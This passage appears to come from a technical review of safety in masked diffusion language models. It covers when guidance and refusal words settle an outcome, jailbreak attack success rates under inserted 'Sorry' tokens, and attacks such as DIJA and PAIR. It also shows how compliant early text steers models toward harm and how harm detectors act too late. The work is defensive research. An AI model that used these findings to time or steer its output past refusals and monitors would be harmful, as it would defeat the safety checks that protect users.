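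The commitment horizon is the earliest point at which a developer can switch guidance off for good and lose no more than a chosen amount of final success. Switching it off at any later point must also stay within that limit, so a brief stretch in which guidance looks unnecessary does not count.

The theory guarantees only that the horizon comes no later than the end of the run, when switching off the intervention makes no difference. Experiments are needed to find out whether it comes early.

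### Thirteen tasks on LLaDA

Zhou and colleagues looked for horizons in the Instruct version of LLaDA on 13 subtasks with 200 prompts each. The subtasks included using given keywords, meeting a length requirement, writing with positive sentiment and avoiding commas. The model generated 64 tokens, one per step. The researchers used fixed rules to judge whether a response succeeded, except for sentiment, where they used a small classifier.

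They first varied the strength of guidance and sorted the prompts into four groups. About 62% needed guidance to succeed, 23% succeeded without it, 9% did worse with it, and 4% failed at every strength. The remaining 2% fit none of these groups. The proportions were nearly the same for Dream. They varied widely between subtasks, so a task's average success rate hides the fact that guidance helps some prompts and harms others.

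To find the horizons, they recorded one guided run per prompt and went back to seven points between 5% and 60% of the way through. From each point they finished the text 24 times with guidance and 24 times without. A prompt received a horizon if, from some point onwards, the unguided runs succeeded at least 90% of the time and came within 10 points of the guided ones. Guidance also had to have made a difference earlier. Adding up the results for all 13 subtasks gives:

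| Result | Prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance helped, then became unnecessary | 905 | 35% |
| Success without any guidance | 696 | 27% |
| Guidance still needed at the last point tested | 132 | 5% |
| Success threshold never reached, with or without guidance | 774 | 30% |
| Other, including harm from guidance | 93 | 4% |

Only 905 prompts, about a third of the total, had a horizon. Among these, the median for each subtask fell between 15% and 45% of the run, when the sampler had yet to commit 55% to 85% of the tokens. For these prompts, the constraint was therefore effectively satisfied while most of the text was still missing. When responses grew from 32 to 128 tokens, the median horizon rose from 22% to 45% for tasks with ten keywords but stayed at 15% for length control.

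Zhou and colleagues then tested whether switching guidance off at each prompt's own horizon was "non-inferior" to leaving it on, meaning that any loss was convincingly smaller than a preset margin of 3 percentage points. They chose the switching point using half of the continuations and measured success on the other half, so that a lucky choice could not inflate the result. All 13 subtasks passed, with differences from −2.4 to +4.2 points. In the sentiment task, late guidance was harmful, and switching it off improved the results. Switching guidance off also made the text more fluent in 11 of the 12 subtasks where at least one prompt could switch.

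The test is more lenient than it sounds, because prompts that never reached a safe switching point kept their guidance and counted as exact ties. In one subtask this was true of all 200 prompts, so that subtask could not fail. Counting only the prompts that switched, five of the other 12 subtasks missed the 3-point margin, though all 12 met a 5-point margin. When all 2,600 prompts were run again, runs that used the recorded horizons succeeded about 4 points less often than runs with full guidance. Zhou and colleagues attribute most of this gap to how they selected the prompts, but the horizon may also vary between runs.

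A developer does not know each prompt's horizon and would probably choose one switching time for all prompts, which has to be late. In a three-task version of the experiment, a common switching time came close to full guidance only at about 45% to 60% of the run, even though the analysis left out every prompt without a horizon. A broader test included all the prompts and made the sampler commit at least four tokens per step after the switch. In 10 of its 13 subtasks, guidance had to stay on for at least 80% of the run to keep the loss under 3 points. A common switching time must suit the slowest prompts, and in a safety setting an attacker would look for those prompts.

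None of the 13 constraints concerns safety, and there are reasons to expect safety to behave differently. Classifier-free guidance strengthens the prompt's influence on the output, so it could favour compliance with a harmful request, whereas a safety intervention has to work against the prompt. Also, a keyword constraint is satisfied once the word appears, while a harmless response can turn harmful at any later token. Of the 13 tasks, avoiding commas is the most similar in form to safety, since one comma anywhere means failure. It had a horizon for 147 of its 200 prompts, with a median of 22% of the run. That is mildly encouraging, but punctuation is a matter of style, and the model can leave out commas without resisting a request.

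### Whether particular tokens hold the outcome in place

Zhou and colleagues tested whether an early horizon means only that the sampler has already written the required keyword. At the halfway point of 100 successful runs, they replaced a committed keyword with a different token, which the sampler could not change. The keyword reappeared elsewhere in 96% of the guided continuations and 92% of the unguided ones, typically about five words away. Some texts had already contained the keyword twice, but among those with a single occurrence the figures were still 94% and 88%.

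The outcome was therefore more robust than any token that expressed it, because the request for the keyword was still in the prompt and half the positions could still be filled with it. In the two-outcome example, the committed tokens contain all the information about how a run will end. In a real run, the prompt also influences every step, so the text can recover after a bad token.

Zhou and colleagues took 396 prompts on which guided runs had failed, remasked three committed positions partway through, and resumed guidance. Among runs that had come close to success and then lost it, remasking halfway to the horizon raised the success rate from 37% to 55%. Among runs that had never come close, the rate rose from 9% to 24%. The choice of positions made little difference. A computationally intensive method that estimated each position's effect on the committor did no better overall than choosing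 by the model's confidence, even though the two methods often picked different tokens. Committed tokens had evidently been preventing some of these runs from succeeding, but no particular token seems to have been responsible.

### Which tokens the sampler commits first

Evidence on whether the first tokens carry the content of a response is mixed, and the order appears to depend on the task.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of Decoding Biases in Masked Diffusion Models*, tracked LLaDA as it solved school mathematics word problems from GSM8K. When the sampler chose tokens by confidence and the response was not divided into blocks, it filled in both ends first and worked towards the middle. Nearly 40% of the tokens it committed were trivial ones such as spaces, full stops and "the", against about 20% for a left-to-right model. This share was high throughout the run,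 so it is better evidence of a general bias towards easy tokens than of a tendency to commit them first. The bias reduced accuracy, which rose steadily when the researchers made the sampler reject trivial tokens more often.

Filling in the ends of a response first can fix its length, and perhaps its final answer, before the model has generated any reasoning. On GSM8K, the confidence rule reached 59.1% accuracy, compared with 77.9% when the sampler filled in blocks from left to right. The confidence rule did better than blocks on small Sudoku puzzles, where the text has no built-in order of reasoning.

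*What Gets Unmasked First?* (Wang, Devasier and Li, 2026) reports the opposite order when LLaDA and Dream turn lists of facts, such as a person, a relation and a birthplace, into sentences. LLaDA committed the names of people and things 39% of the way through the run on average, function words at 58%, words for the relations at 60% and punctuation at 63%. Dream also started with the names. The names were easy to predict because the models could copy them from the prompt. In a mathematics problem, the easiest tokens to predict are often layout and punctuation. Both results fit a sampler that commits the most predictable tokens first.

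Fine-tuning LLaDA on the facts task made the sampler commit the first full stop before most of the content words. The share of content words committed before that full stop fell from 61% to 18%. The early full stops and end markers fixed the length of the text, and the model then had to leave facts out or invent some to fill the space. Wang, Devasier and Li multiplied the confidence of these tokens by a constant below 1, which delays them without retraining the model. This raised BLEU-4, a measure of overlap with reference texts, by 9.4 points. Because only the order of commitment changed, the result is direct evidence that early tokens, even full stops, constrain later ones.

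These findings may explain why length control had the earliest horizon in the study by Zhou and colleagues, since a sampler that commits end markers early also fixes the length early. Refusals might also be fixed early because they often consist of predictable stock phrases, but neither study of unmasking order included harmful requests.

*Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models* (Lu, 2026) measured when LLaDA's predictions stop changing rather than when the sampler commits them. The base model filled gaps in short Wikipedia passages over 32 steps. Its predictions for numbers settled first, after 3.4 steps on average, then nouns (4.1), verbs (4.5), function words (4.9) and punctuation (5.0). The differences are small, and the model could see 60% of each passage from the start, so the task was very different from writing a response from nothing.

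In a second experiment in the same paper, which bears more directly on early commitment, Lu masked 20% of the tokens again at one step and let the model continue. The damage was greatest around the middle of the run, where accuracy fell by about 11 points, almost all of it at the masked positions. At step 2 accuracy fell by only 3 points, but nearly all of that loss was at other positions. Early disturbances therefore spread through the text, as the context mechanism predicts, while the larger effects of later ones stayed mostly at the masked positions. This suggests that a developer who wants to change the direction of the whole text has more reason to intervene near the start, even though disturbances in the middle do the most total damage.

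### Answers that appear early, and answers that disappear

The sampler produces a full draft at every step, so researchers can check whether the final answer is already in it. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, did this for LLaDA on GSM8K, and their headline figure is that up to 97% of problems have the right answer in the draft by the halfway point. That figure comes from random unmasking:

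| Unmasking rule | Right answer by 25% of steps | By 50% of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 88.5% | 97.2% |
| Confidence, in blocks | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| Confidence, in blocks, with "Answer:" added near the end | 59.7% | 75.8% |

With confidence-based unmasking, the rule most models use, only a quarter of the answers had appeared by halfway through the run. The comparison with random unmasking does not isolate the effect of the rule, because the random runs treated all 256 positions as one block while the confidence runs used blocks of 32. The confidence runs therefore could not fill in an answer at the end of the text until late in the run. Adding the word "Answer:" in advance made a large difference, presumably because it marked where the answer would go. The early token acts through the same context mechanism here, but a researcher placed it instead of the sampler.

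The percentages also overstate how much was settled, because Li, Zhou and colleagues counted only problems that the model eventually got right. This excludes any case in which the model had the right answer early and then lost it. The decoding method they built on the observation avoids this problem. It measures the gap between the scores of the two best candidates at the answer's positions and, once the gap is large enough, fills in all the remaining tokens in one step. This reduced the number of steps by up to a factor of 3.4 with little loss of accuracy. *Just on Time* (2026) applies a similar test to each position separately and commits each token as soon as its prediction looks stable.

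Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Time Is a Feature*, included the failures. They checked the draft at every one of 64 steps and compared how often it was right at the end with how often it had been right at any point. These are LLaDA's results for responses of 128 tokens:

| Test | Right at the end | Right at some step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.5% | 80.5% |
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 27.4% | 40.2% |
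| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 84.0% | 91.3% |
| Countdown (reaching a target number) | 20.3% | 28.1% |

The model had a correct answer and then lost it in 12% of GSM8K problems. In one example, the draft contained the correct answer, 25, at step 55 of 64, but the finished response had 2. The lost answers were predictions for positions the sampler had not yet committed, and new context changed them.

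Some of the correct drafts were probably lucky guesses, which are more likely when a model has 64 chances. If the model had produced most of the correct answers consistently, a vote across the steps should recover many of them. But a vote that gave later steps more weight improved LLaDA's accuracy by only 1.5 points on average, and a vote with equal weights lowered it slightly on GSM8K.

The two studies are compatible. When the final answer is right, it often appears well before the end, but a right answer in an early draft does not prove that the outcome is settled. Neither study estimated a committor. A single draft shows the output to which the model currently assigns the highest probability, and that output may still have only a modest chance of surviving. A monitor that checks early drafts for signs of harm would face the same difficulty.

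### Samplers that can revise tokens

Several recent samplers can change committed tokens. The simplest is ReMDM, from *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling* (2025). At each step, a committed token returns to the mask with probability σ. Setting σ to 0 gives the ordinary sampler. If σ were 2% at every step, a token committed near the start would have about a 70% chance of returning to the mask at least once in the next 60 steps. Remasking also allows a run to continue for more steps than the response has tokens, as the survey *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025) points out, so a developer can use extra computation for corrections.

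Other methods choose which tokens to reopen. RemeDi, the model in *Don't Settle Too Early* (2025), learns to score the reliability of its own tokens and masks the doubtful ones again once it has more context. In the published examples, it corrects arithmetic and inserts or deletes words. It had usually predicted the reopened tokens with fairly low confidence. A stock phrase predicted with high confidence would be less likely to be reopened, even if it had sent the response in the wrong direction.

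Researchers disagree about whether a token should be masked before it is revised. *Targeted Remasking* (2026) proposes masking doubtful tokens instead of editing them directly. *Revise, Don't Freeze* (2026) objects that masking and then replacing a token takes at least two steps, and presents a sampler that can replace one visible token with another in a single step.

Even when the sampler can reopen a committed token, the same token may well come back, because the model predicts the position again from text that the old token helped to shape. When Zhou and colleagues masked a committed keyword halfway through a run, the keyword returned to its original position in more than 70% of continuations.

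Revision can also either correct a response that began badly or remove an initial refusal.

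## When a response becomes safe or unsafe

Researchers who study refusals usually add refusal words to a response and check whether the finished text is safer. They find that adding these words early has a large effect. But researchers who look for signs of harm inside the model find that those signs are weak at first and grow during denoising. These findings are compatible because the point at which an outcome is settled, the last point at which an intervention can change it, and the point at which it becomes detectable may all be different.

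### Forcing "Sorry" into a response

The evidence that a response's safety depends on the denoising path comes from an experiment by Li and colleagues. They gave LLaDA-Instruct jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection, and had it write each 128-token response as a single block in 64 steps. They forced "Sorry" into the first position at step 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 and let the sampler continue from there. The earlier they inserted the word, the lower the attack success rate. Early insertion reduced that rate by about 22.6 percentage points more than insertion in the middle of the run.

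In a related test, fixing "Sorry" as the first token from the start of generation lowered ASR by 24.3 points. If the two tests had the same baseline, inserting the word halfway through lowered it by less than 2 points. Unmodified LLaDA had an ASR of about 24% on this collection in the paper's main tests, so an early "Sorry" seems to have prevented nearly all the harmful responses.

A decline like this can occur even if no step is special. In the earlier example with two outcomes, a refusing token at the start raises the probability of a refusal from 40% to 73%. After three answering tokens, that probability is down to 1%, and forcing a refusing token raises it only to 4% because the tokens already there outweigh it. By step 32 of the real experiment, the sampler had committed about 64 tokens.

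Inserting "Sorry" at step 32 is also a different kind of edit from inserting it at step 1. At step 1 the first position is blank, but by step 32 the sampler has probably filled it, so "Sorry" replaces a word in a half-written answer. The result may be an apology followed by the rest of that answer. The experiment is good evidence that one word cannot make a half-written harmful response safe, but weaker evidence of when the harmful outcome became inevitable, because replacing the whole opening sentence might still have worked at step 32.

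Left-to-right models have a similar weakness, known as shallow alignment, in which safety training mostly affects the first few words of a response. Li and colleagues accept the similarity but expect the effect to be stronger in diffusion models, because the order of generation is not fixed and each prediction uses context from both sides. Confirming this would require a matched test on both kinds of model.

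### Separating time from position

A diffusion model does not have to commit the opening words first, so a word's timing and its position can have separate effects. In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tried to measure each effect. They first recorded the steps and positions at which "sorry" and "can't" were most often the top prediction in LLaDA-Instruct and Dream-Instruct. Both words were concentrated in the first 8% of steps and roughly the first 8% of positions. These figures include predictions that the sampler masked again instead of keeping.

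They then placed a one-sentence refusal in the response before decoding began, at one of five positions, and let the model fill in the rest of the 128 tokens. The prompts were harmful requests from a benchmark called StrongREJECT. The table gives the ASR for the base models, which had not been trained as assistants:

| Model | No refusal added | At the start | 12.5% through | 25% through | 50% through | 75% through |
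|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Base | 86.26% | 7.67% | 16.61% | 35.14% | 35.46% | 41.85% |
| Dream-Base | 66.45% | 10.86% | 24.60% | 35.78% | 48.56% | 60.38% |

The Instruct models had an ASR below 2% without intervention, so they had little room to improve. For LLaDA-Base, inserting a refusal three quarters of the way through the response still halved the ASR, but inserting one at the start was far more effective. A published example suggests why. A base model's response begins by complying with the request, but after the inserted refusal partway through, the rest is a warning. The refusal changed the text after it much more than the text before it.

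Wang and colleagues conclude that tokens committed in the earliest steps strongly influence safety even when they are not at the beginning of the response. They call this "shallow-step alignment". But the refusal was present from the start in every run, and only its position varied. The results show that position matters a great deal and that a refusal fixed before decoding can help almost anywhere, but not that the same refusal would have helped less if added later.

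*Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models* reports the reverse effect, in which compliant text that appears early or partway through a run can turn even an aligned model towards a harmful answer.

Researchers disagree about which part of a response matters most for safety. Xie, Song and Luo (2025), in *Where to Start Alignment?*, found that LLaDA can open with a refusal and then abandon it, and they argue that the middle matters more than the opening. However, they used different kinds of phrase at the two positions, so their comparison mixes the effects of position and wording. Wang and colleagues used the same text at every position and found that the opening had the most influence.

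In ordinary decoding, the step at which a token is committed is hard to separate from its position in the text. When Xie and colleagues followed LLaDA as it wrote 128-token responses in 32 steps, the average position of newly committed tokens rose almost linearly with the step number, for both harmless and harmful prompts. Decoding in blocks would produce much of this pattern by itself. Huang and colleagues tested LLaDA without blocks and found that it filled in both ends of its mathematics answers first. But when a sampler does move roughly from left to right, a finding that refusals appear in early steps is hard to distinguish from a finding that they appear at the beginning of the text.

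One way to test whether safety depends on the opening words is to change the decoding order. In *A2D*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested LLaDA with five orders, including left to right, right to left and random. Against PAIR, an automated method for producing jailbreak prompts, LLaDA's attack success rate was between 71% and 77% in every order. Right-to-left decoding leaves the opening words until last, so the rate should have changed visibly if safety depended mainly on having those words in place early. Perhaps the prompts had already determined most of these outcomes before decoding began. Dream's results varied more with the order, but its right-to-left responses consisted mostly of end markers and were safe only because they had almost no content.

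### Which runs received the refusal word

Wang and colleagues varied the timing of the intervention in a second experiment, which used a single word instead of a sentence. They took 100 harmful prompts from several sources and, in each set of runs, checked the model's predictions at step 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64. If "sorry" or "can't" was the top prediction at any masked position at that step, they committed that word immediately. Otherwise, they did not intervene.

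For the two base models, committing the word in the first few steps lowered the ASR, but committing it later helped less, and the benefit had mostly disappeared after step 8. For the Instruct models, early commitment kept the ASR low, but the ASR rose towards its usual level when the word was committed at around steps 16 to 32. The researchers infer that committed tokens influence safety most during a narrow window at the start of a run.

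The rule for choosing runs could produce much of this decline. Suppose that 60% of runs would end in a harmful response, and that committing a refusal word at any step always prevents this. If a refusal word is the top prediction in half of those runs at step 2, the intervention reduces the ASR to 30%. If it is the top prediction in a tenth of them at step 16, the ASR falls only to 54%. The measured benefit drops from 30 percentage points to 6, even though committing the word is equally effective at both steps.

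The paper's measurements make this a serious possibility, because refusal words were the top prediction mainly in the first 8% of steps. A fairer test would take only the runs in which a refusal word was available at a given step, commit that word in a random half, and compare the halves. This would also account for runs that were going to refuse anyway, in which committing the word changes nothing.

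Li and colleagues avoided the problem by forcing "Sorry" into every run, but their late insertions probably overwrote existing text. The two experiments have different weaknesses and agree on the direction of the effect, so an early refusal word probably has more effect than a late one. How quickly the effect fades is much less certain.

The ASRs in the two papers are not comparable because Wang and colleagues used Llama-Guard-3-8B as the judge, while Li and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini. When Li and colleagues compared judges on LLaDA's responses to WildJailbreak, Llama-Guard rated 7.75% of the responses harmful and GPT-4o-mini rated 23.95% harmful. Human raters, who judged only whether the model had tried to refuse, arrived at 22.5%.

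The attacks may also differ. On one benchmark, Wang and colleagues report an ASR of 8% for LLaDA-Instruct against DIJA, an attack designed for diffusion models. *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (Lee, Han and Kim, 2026) reports 85.5% for the same model, benchmark and attack. The judge cannot be the cause of this gap, because two human raters who checked the responses from Wang and colleagues' test found only 12% and 14% of them harmful. The two groups presumably set up the attack differently, and about half of the prompts in the single-word experiment probably came from the milder version.

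### Refusals as stock phrases

A forced refusal might work because the model identifies the request as harmful once it has begun to decline. It might also work because "Sorry" is the first word of a stock refusal, which the model completes before ending the response.

LLaDA-Instruct's refusals are formulaic. Wang and colleagues found that 97% of its safe responses to StrongREJECT prompts combined an apology with a statement that it can't assist. The share was 95% or more on two of the other three sets of prompts and 85% on the third. If a model has learned one formula for declining, a single word from it can make all the other words in it likely at once. This fits the earlier finding that samplers commit the most predictable tokens first.

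The base models provide stronger evidence for the formula. LLaDA-Base answered 86% of the harmful requests without intervention, so it had little tendency to refuse that a forced phrase could trigger. Yet forcing a refusal at the start cut its attack success rate to 8%. The simplest explanation is that the model continued the text consistently, since in most writing a refusal is not followed by the thing refused.

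The response is safe under either explanation, but the explanation affects how widely the result applies. A forced "Sorry" would be less closely tied to refusal in a model that declines in varied language, or that usually helps with the harmless part of a request. An apology that isn't a refusal, such as "Sorry for the delay", would be a useful control. If it also lowered the ASR, the word itself would be responsible, and we would learn little from the experiment about when a response becomes a refusal.

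### Refusal signals in unsafe runs

Refusal words also appear in runs that end badly. Wang and colleagues compiled a list of words that the Instruct model predicts more often than the base model in the early part of responses to harmful requests. They then followed these words across the first 16 positions of each response:

| Final answer | A listed word was the top prediction at some step | The sampler committed a listed word | Average persistence |
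|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, unsafe | 98% | 4.1% | 7.4 steps |
| LLaDA, safe | 100% | 98% | 21.3 steps |
| Dream, unsafe | 96% | 2% | 4.9 steps |
| Dream, safe | 100% | 100% | 18.8 steps |

Persistence is the longest series of consecutive steps before commitment in which the combined probability of the listed words stays above a low threshold, about 0.6% for LLaDA and 0.2% for Dream. So in nearly every unsafe run, a refusal word was the top prediction at some position for a time, but the sampler did not commit it and other words replaced it.

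If this is right, a refusal in the early predictions does not mean the model will refuse, and a method that counts early refusal words would pass almost every unsafe run. But the 98% figure probably overstates how often the model came close to refusing. LLaDA's list includes "sorry" and "cannot", but also "but", "information" and "provide", which could just as easily belong to a harmful explanation. The researchers removed words that were common in responses to harmless prompts, but those prompts were programming problems, whose answers contain little ordinary prose.

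The difference in commitment rates is also less surprising because nearly all of LLaDA's safe answers were stock refusals, which required the sampler to commit refusal words. The difference in persistence is more informative, though its cause is unclear. Persistent refusal signals may lead to safe answers, or an obviously harmful prompt may produce both. The researchers tested the first possibility with a decoding method that commits refusal words once they have persisted for three steps. The method lowered the ASR in most of their tests.

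### When the outcome is settled

None of these experiments estimated the committor, so none directly measured when the outcome of an undisturbed run is settled. Much of the indirect evidence suggests that the prompt often settles the outcome before the first step.

LLaDA-Instruct gave unsafe answers to only about 1.3% of the plain StrongREJECT prompts. The average probability of a safe answer was therefore nearly 99% while the responses were still all masks, and for most of these prompts the outcome was almost certain before the first denoising step. Some attacks have the opposite effect. Li and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 98.65% for DIJA against LLaDA, so a harmful outcome was nearly certain from the start under that attack.

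Intermediate ASRs are harder to interpret. An ASR of 24% could mean that every prompt succeeds 24% of the time, in which case chance events during the run determine each outcome. It could also mean that 24% of the prompts always succeed and the rest always fail.

Li and colleagues ran a test that helps distinguish these cases, although they designed it for another purpose. With their own defence switched on, LLaDA gave harmful responses to 24% of the prompts from an attack called PAD. They then generated five responses per prompt with different amounts of randomness, and at least one was harmful for 36% of the prompts. If every response had an independent 24% chance of being harmful, that figure would have been about 75%. For Dream, the figure rose from 37% to 40%, compared with about 90% if the chances were independent. Most prompts evidently led to the same outcome almost every time. The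 defence bases part of its response on the prompt, which makes outcomes more repeatable, so outcomes may vary more in unprotected models.

In some runs, the outcome does seem undecided at the start. Li and colleagues examined a few jailbreak prompts during LLaDA's first three steps and found that, in one of the network's deep layers, refusal words and compliance words both had high probabilities at different positions. By the output layer, the predictions had usually shifted towards one or the other. Early steps could matter a great deal for prompts like these, because the word the sampler commits first could determine whether the model refuses or complies.

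*Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* describes a more gradual process, in which denoising suppresses unsafe content a little more at each step. The paper offers this as a reason diffusion models resist many jailbreaks designed for left-to-right models. If suppression builds up this way, there may be no single early moment when a response becomes safe.

### How long the outcome can be changed

An intervention can still change a settled outcome. How long it can do so depends on its strength and on how much the model resists harmful text already in place.

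Jeung and colleagues measured that resistance using 150 harmful requests with harmful responses written by LLaDA-Base. They revealed each response one token at a time and, at every point, compared the base model's next predictions with those of two aligned models, LLaDA-Instruct and LLaDA-1.5. They measured the difference with KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The divergence was large for the first few tokens and then fell quickly, whether the tokens were revealed from left to right, in order of confidence or at random.

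Safety training therefore strongly discouraged a harmful response at the beginning, but had little effect once part of the response was written. Some of this decline would happen with any two related models, because extra context makes the next word easier to predict and both models then tend to agree. Repeating the measurement with harmless responses would show how much of the decline this explains. The experiment also forces every run along a harmful path, so it measures how well the models recover from harmful text, not when they would normally begin to write it.

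Further training can prevent the decline in masked diffusion. Jeung and colleagues trained LLaDA-1.5 further on partly masked harmful responses, teaching it to predict end markers at the masked positions. Afterwards, its predictions remained far from the base model's throughout the response, in all three orders. Safety is therefore concentrated in the early steps at least partly because of how developers trained these models, and a model trained differently might better support late interventions.

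### When harm can be detected

Lee and colleagues looked for signs of harm in LLaDA while it generated the first 32-token block of its responses to harmful prompts. They scored each token by how closely the network's internal representation of it matched a "harmful direction", a pattern that separates harmful examples from harmless ones. Scores were low early in the block, higher in the middle and highest towards the end.

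Refusals appear in the first few steps because a single word is enough to identify a stock refusal, and the model tends to predict that word early. Harmful content can take longer to become visible. A harmful answer may open with words that would suit any answer, with the harmful details written in later steps, so the harm score can still be low after the outcome is settled.

Lee and colleagues also tracked "risky" tokens, whose harm scores were above the normal range for harmless text when the sampler committed them. The words could not change afterwards, but the network's representation of them could change with new context. In successful attacks, 80% of the risky tokens were still risky after 32 steps and 72% after 96 steps. In failed attacks, the figures were 64% and 60%. Most risky tokens therefore stay risky even when the final response is safe, so a risky token is only moderate evidence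 about how a run will end.

The prompt also affects how early harm can be detected. In the models that Jeung and colleagues retrained, the probability of an end marker serves as a warning. It was high from the first step when the request was openly harmful, but when the request was disguised, it could stay low until the response began to turn harmful and then rise sharply. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues look for an earlier warning by training simple classifiers on LLaDA's internal representations of the response while every position is still masked. Internal signals may also reveal failures that the text does not. *Step-Wise Refusal Dynamics in Autoregressive and Diffusion Language Models* describes harmful responses with an incomplete internal recovery that is not visible in the output.

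Waiting gives a detector more text to examine, but it also leaves more harmful text to undo. Lee and colleagues varied when their detector checked responses under the DIJA attack. If it flagged a response, the sampler masked the first block and part of the prompt again and rewrote them. The ASR was 59.3% when the check came a quarter of the way through the run and 76% when it came at the end. The paper attributes these results to Dream but elsewhere gives the same 59.3% for LLaDA, so it is unclear which model they describe. More than half of the attacks still succeeded with the early check, which suggests that a quarter of the way through the run may already be too late for this kind of repair under a strong attack.

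## How the Safety-Aware Denoiser steers early steps

The Safety-Aware Denoiser (SAD) makes words typical of unsafe text less likely while most of the response is still masked. It needs no further training and doesn't insert a refusal. A developer supplies a negation set, a collection of example texts to avoid. At each guided step, SAD compares the model's predictions with the words in those texts and moves probability away from those words.

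Yusuf and colleagues adapted the method from image generation. Kim, Kim and colleagues proved an exact formula for removing unsafe outputs from a diffusion model's predictions in *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models* (2025). One quantity in the formula takes too much computation to calculate for a real model, and the estimate that replaces it is the main reason SAD acts mostly at the start of a run.

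### The safe-denoiser identity

Divide all the texts a model might write into safe and unsafe ones. For a given partial text, let π be the probability that it ends up unsafe if an ideal model continues without guidance. This is the committor for an unsafe response. The model's ordinary prediction for any masked position is then a mixture of two others:

ordinary = (1 − π) × safe + π × unsafe

The safe prediction gives the probability of each word among the safe texts that fit the partial text, and the unsafe prediction does the same for the unsafe texts. Solving for the safe prediction gives

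safe = (ordinary − π × unsafe) / (1 − π)

Because 1/(1 − π) = 1 + π/(1 − π), this is the same as

safe = ordinary + β* × (ordinary − unsafe)

where β* = π/(1 − π), the odds that the response will be unsafe. This is the safe-denoiser identity. Kim and colleagues proved it for images, but the proof needs only the division into safe and unsafe outputs, so it holds for text as well.

In the earlier example with two outcomes, suppose that every refusal is safe and every answer is unsafe. The odds of an unsafe response are then 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 at the start. The unguided model's first token is of the refusing type 44% of the time overall and 20% of the time when it answers. The identity gives 0.44 + 1.5 × (0.44 − 0.20) = 0.80, which is the share of refusals that begin with such a token. A sampler that used the identity at every step would write only refusals, each with the same probability as when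 the unguided model refuses.

On a two-dimensional toy dataset, Kim and colleagues found that with half the correct weight, some samples still fell in the unsafe region. With the correct weight, the samples covered the whole safe region and none were unsafe. Twice the correct weight also excluded safe points close to the unsafe ones.

Even with the correct weight, the identity guarantees safe text only if the sampler commits one token at a time. Suppose the safe texts are "lock doors" and "open windows", equally common, and the only unsafe text is "open doors". With both positions masked, the exact safe prediction gives each word a probability of 50% in its position. A sampler that commits both words in the same step will write "open doors" a quarter of the time. If the sampler instead commits "open" first, the next safe prediction rules out "doors". LLaDA commits about two tokens per step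 in the jailbreak tests, so even a perfect safe denoiser would not guarantee safe text there.

### How the exact weight changes during a run

With masks as the noise, β* has a simple form. All the texts that fit the visible tokens are equally likely to produce that partial text when masked. This probability therefore appears in both halves of the odds and cancels:

β* = (probability of unsafe texts that fit) / (probability of safe texts that fit)

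The formula doesn't include the noise level, so the exact weight changes during the run only when the visible tokens provide evidence about the outcome. In the two-outcome example, it starts at 1.5, then rises to 6 if the first token is the answering type or falls to 0.375 if it is the refusing type.

When the whole response is masked, it is consistent with every possible text, so β* equals the odds, before generation begins, that the response will be unsafe. If 1% of responses are unsafe, β* is about 0.01. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues, 2024) derives the same weight for removing an unwanted class of images. They point out that the weight is usually small at first, because unwanted content is rare and heavy noise makes it hard to detect, and grows only when the unwanted content becomes likely.

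The prompt can change this because it is visible from the start, so exact guidance could be strong at the first step for a dangerous prompt and almost absent for a harmless one. For a prompt that leads to unsafe text 38% of the time, MDLM's average on toxic prompts, the exact weight would be about 0.6 before the model had written anything. For a question about basil, it would be close to zero.

The exact weight has no upper limit. It is 99 when π is 99% and 999 when π is 99.9%, so a small error in π can change the correction tenfold. *Concept Removal Guidance* (2026), a paper on images, notes that practical methods cap the estimated probability for this reason.

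### From a negation set to an unsafe prediction

To use the identity, SAD needs the ordinary prediction, the unsafe prediction and the weight. The neural network supplies the ordinary prediction, and SAD estimates the other two from the negation set, usually 500 to 1,000 texts. For the jailbreak tests, Yusuf and colleagues used responses that another language model had written to harmful requests, rather than the requests themselves, because they wanted the wording and style of harmful answers.

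SAD first measures how well each reference text in the negation set fits the partial response. Under the masking rule, the probability that a reference would turn into that partial response is

q = αₜ^(number of matches) × (1 − αₜ)^(number of masks)

if every visible token matches the reference at the same position, and 0 otherwise. Yusuf and colleagues call this the kernel. The unsafe prediction is an average over the references, weighted by q.

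Suppose the negation set contains "you are awful", "you are stupid", "they are awful" and "that is awful". If the partial response is "you □ □", only the first two references fit. They have the same q, so they receive equal weight. The unsafe prediction gives "are" a probability of 100% in the second position, and "awful" and "stupid" 50% each in the third. With this kernel, the calculation amounts to counting words in the references that still fit.

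If the partial response is "we □ □", no reference matches it, and the average becomes zero divided by zero. In practice, Yusuf and colleagues report, the strict kernel eliminates every reference within a few steps. This is because the partial response is the model's own writing and not a masked copy of a reference.

They therefore use a relaxed kernel, which gives each position one of three scores:

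| Token in the partial response | Score |
|---|---|
| Mask | 1 − αₜ |
| Same as the reference | αₜ × (1 − γ) |
| Different from the reference | αₜ × γ |

For a vocabulary of K tokens, γ is about 1/K, within fixed limits. With 50,000 tokens it is 0.00002, so a mismatch heavily penalizes a reference but no longer eliminates it. The relaxed kernel is not a true probability, since the scores of all possible tokens at one position add up to more than 1. Models that use random tokens as noise would not need this repair, because any token can turn into any other, so a mismatch already has a small positive probability.

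The scores for a whole text are also too small to use directly. If half of a 128-token response is visible and every visible token matches a reference, the product is 0.5 to the power of 128, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. SAD adds the logarithms of the scores and divides the sum by the reference's length, leaving out padding and end markers:

s = (sum of log scores) / length

It then gives each reference a weight proportional to eˢ.

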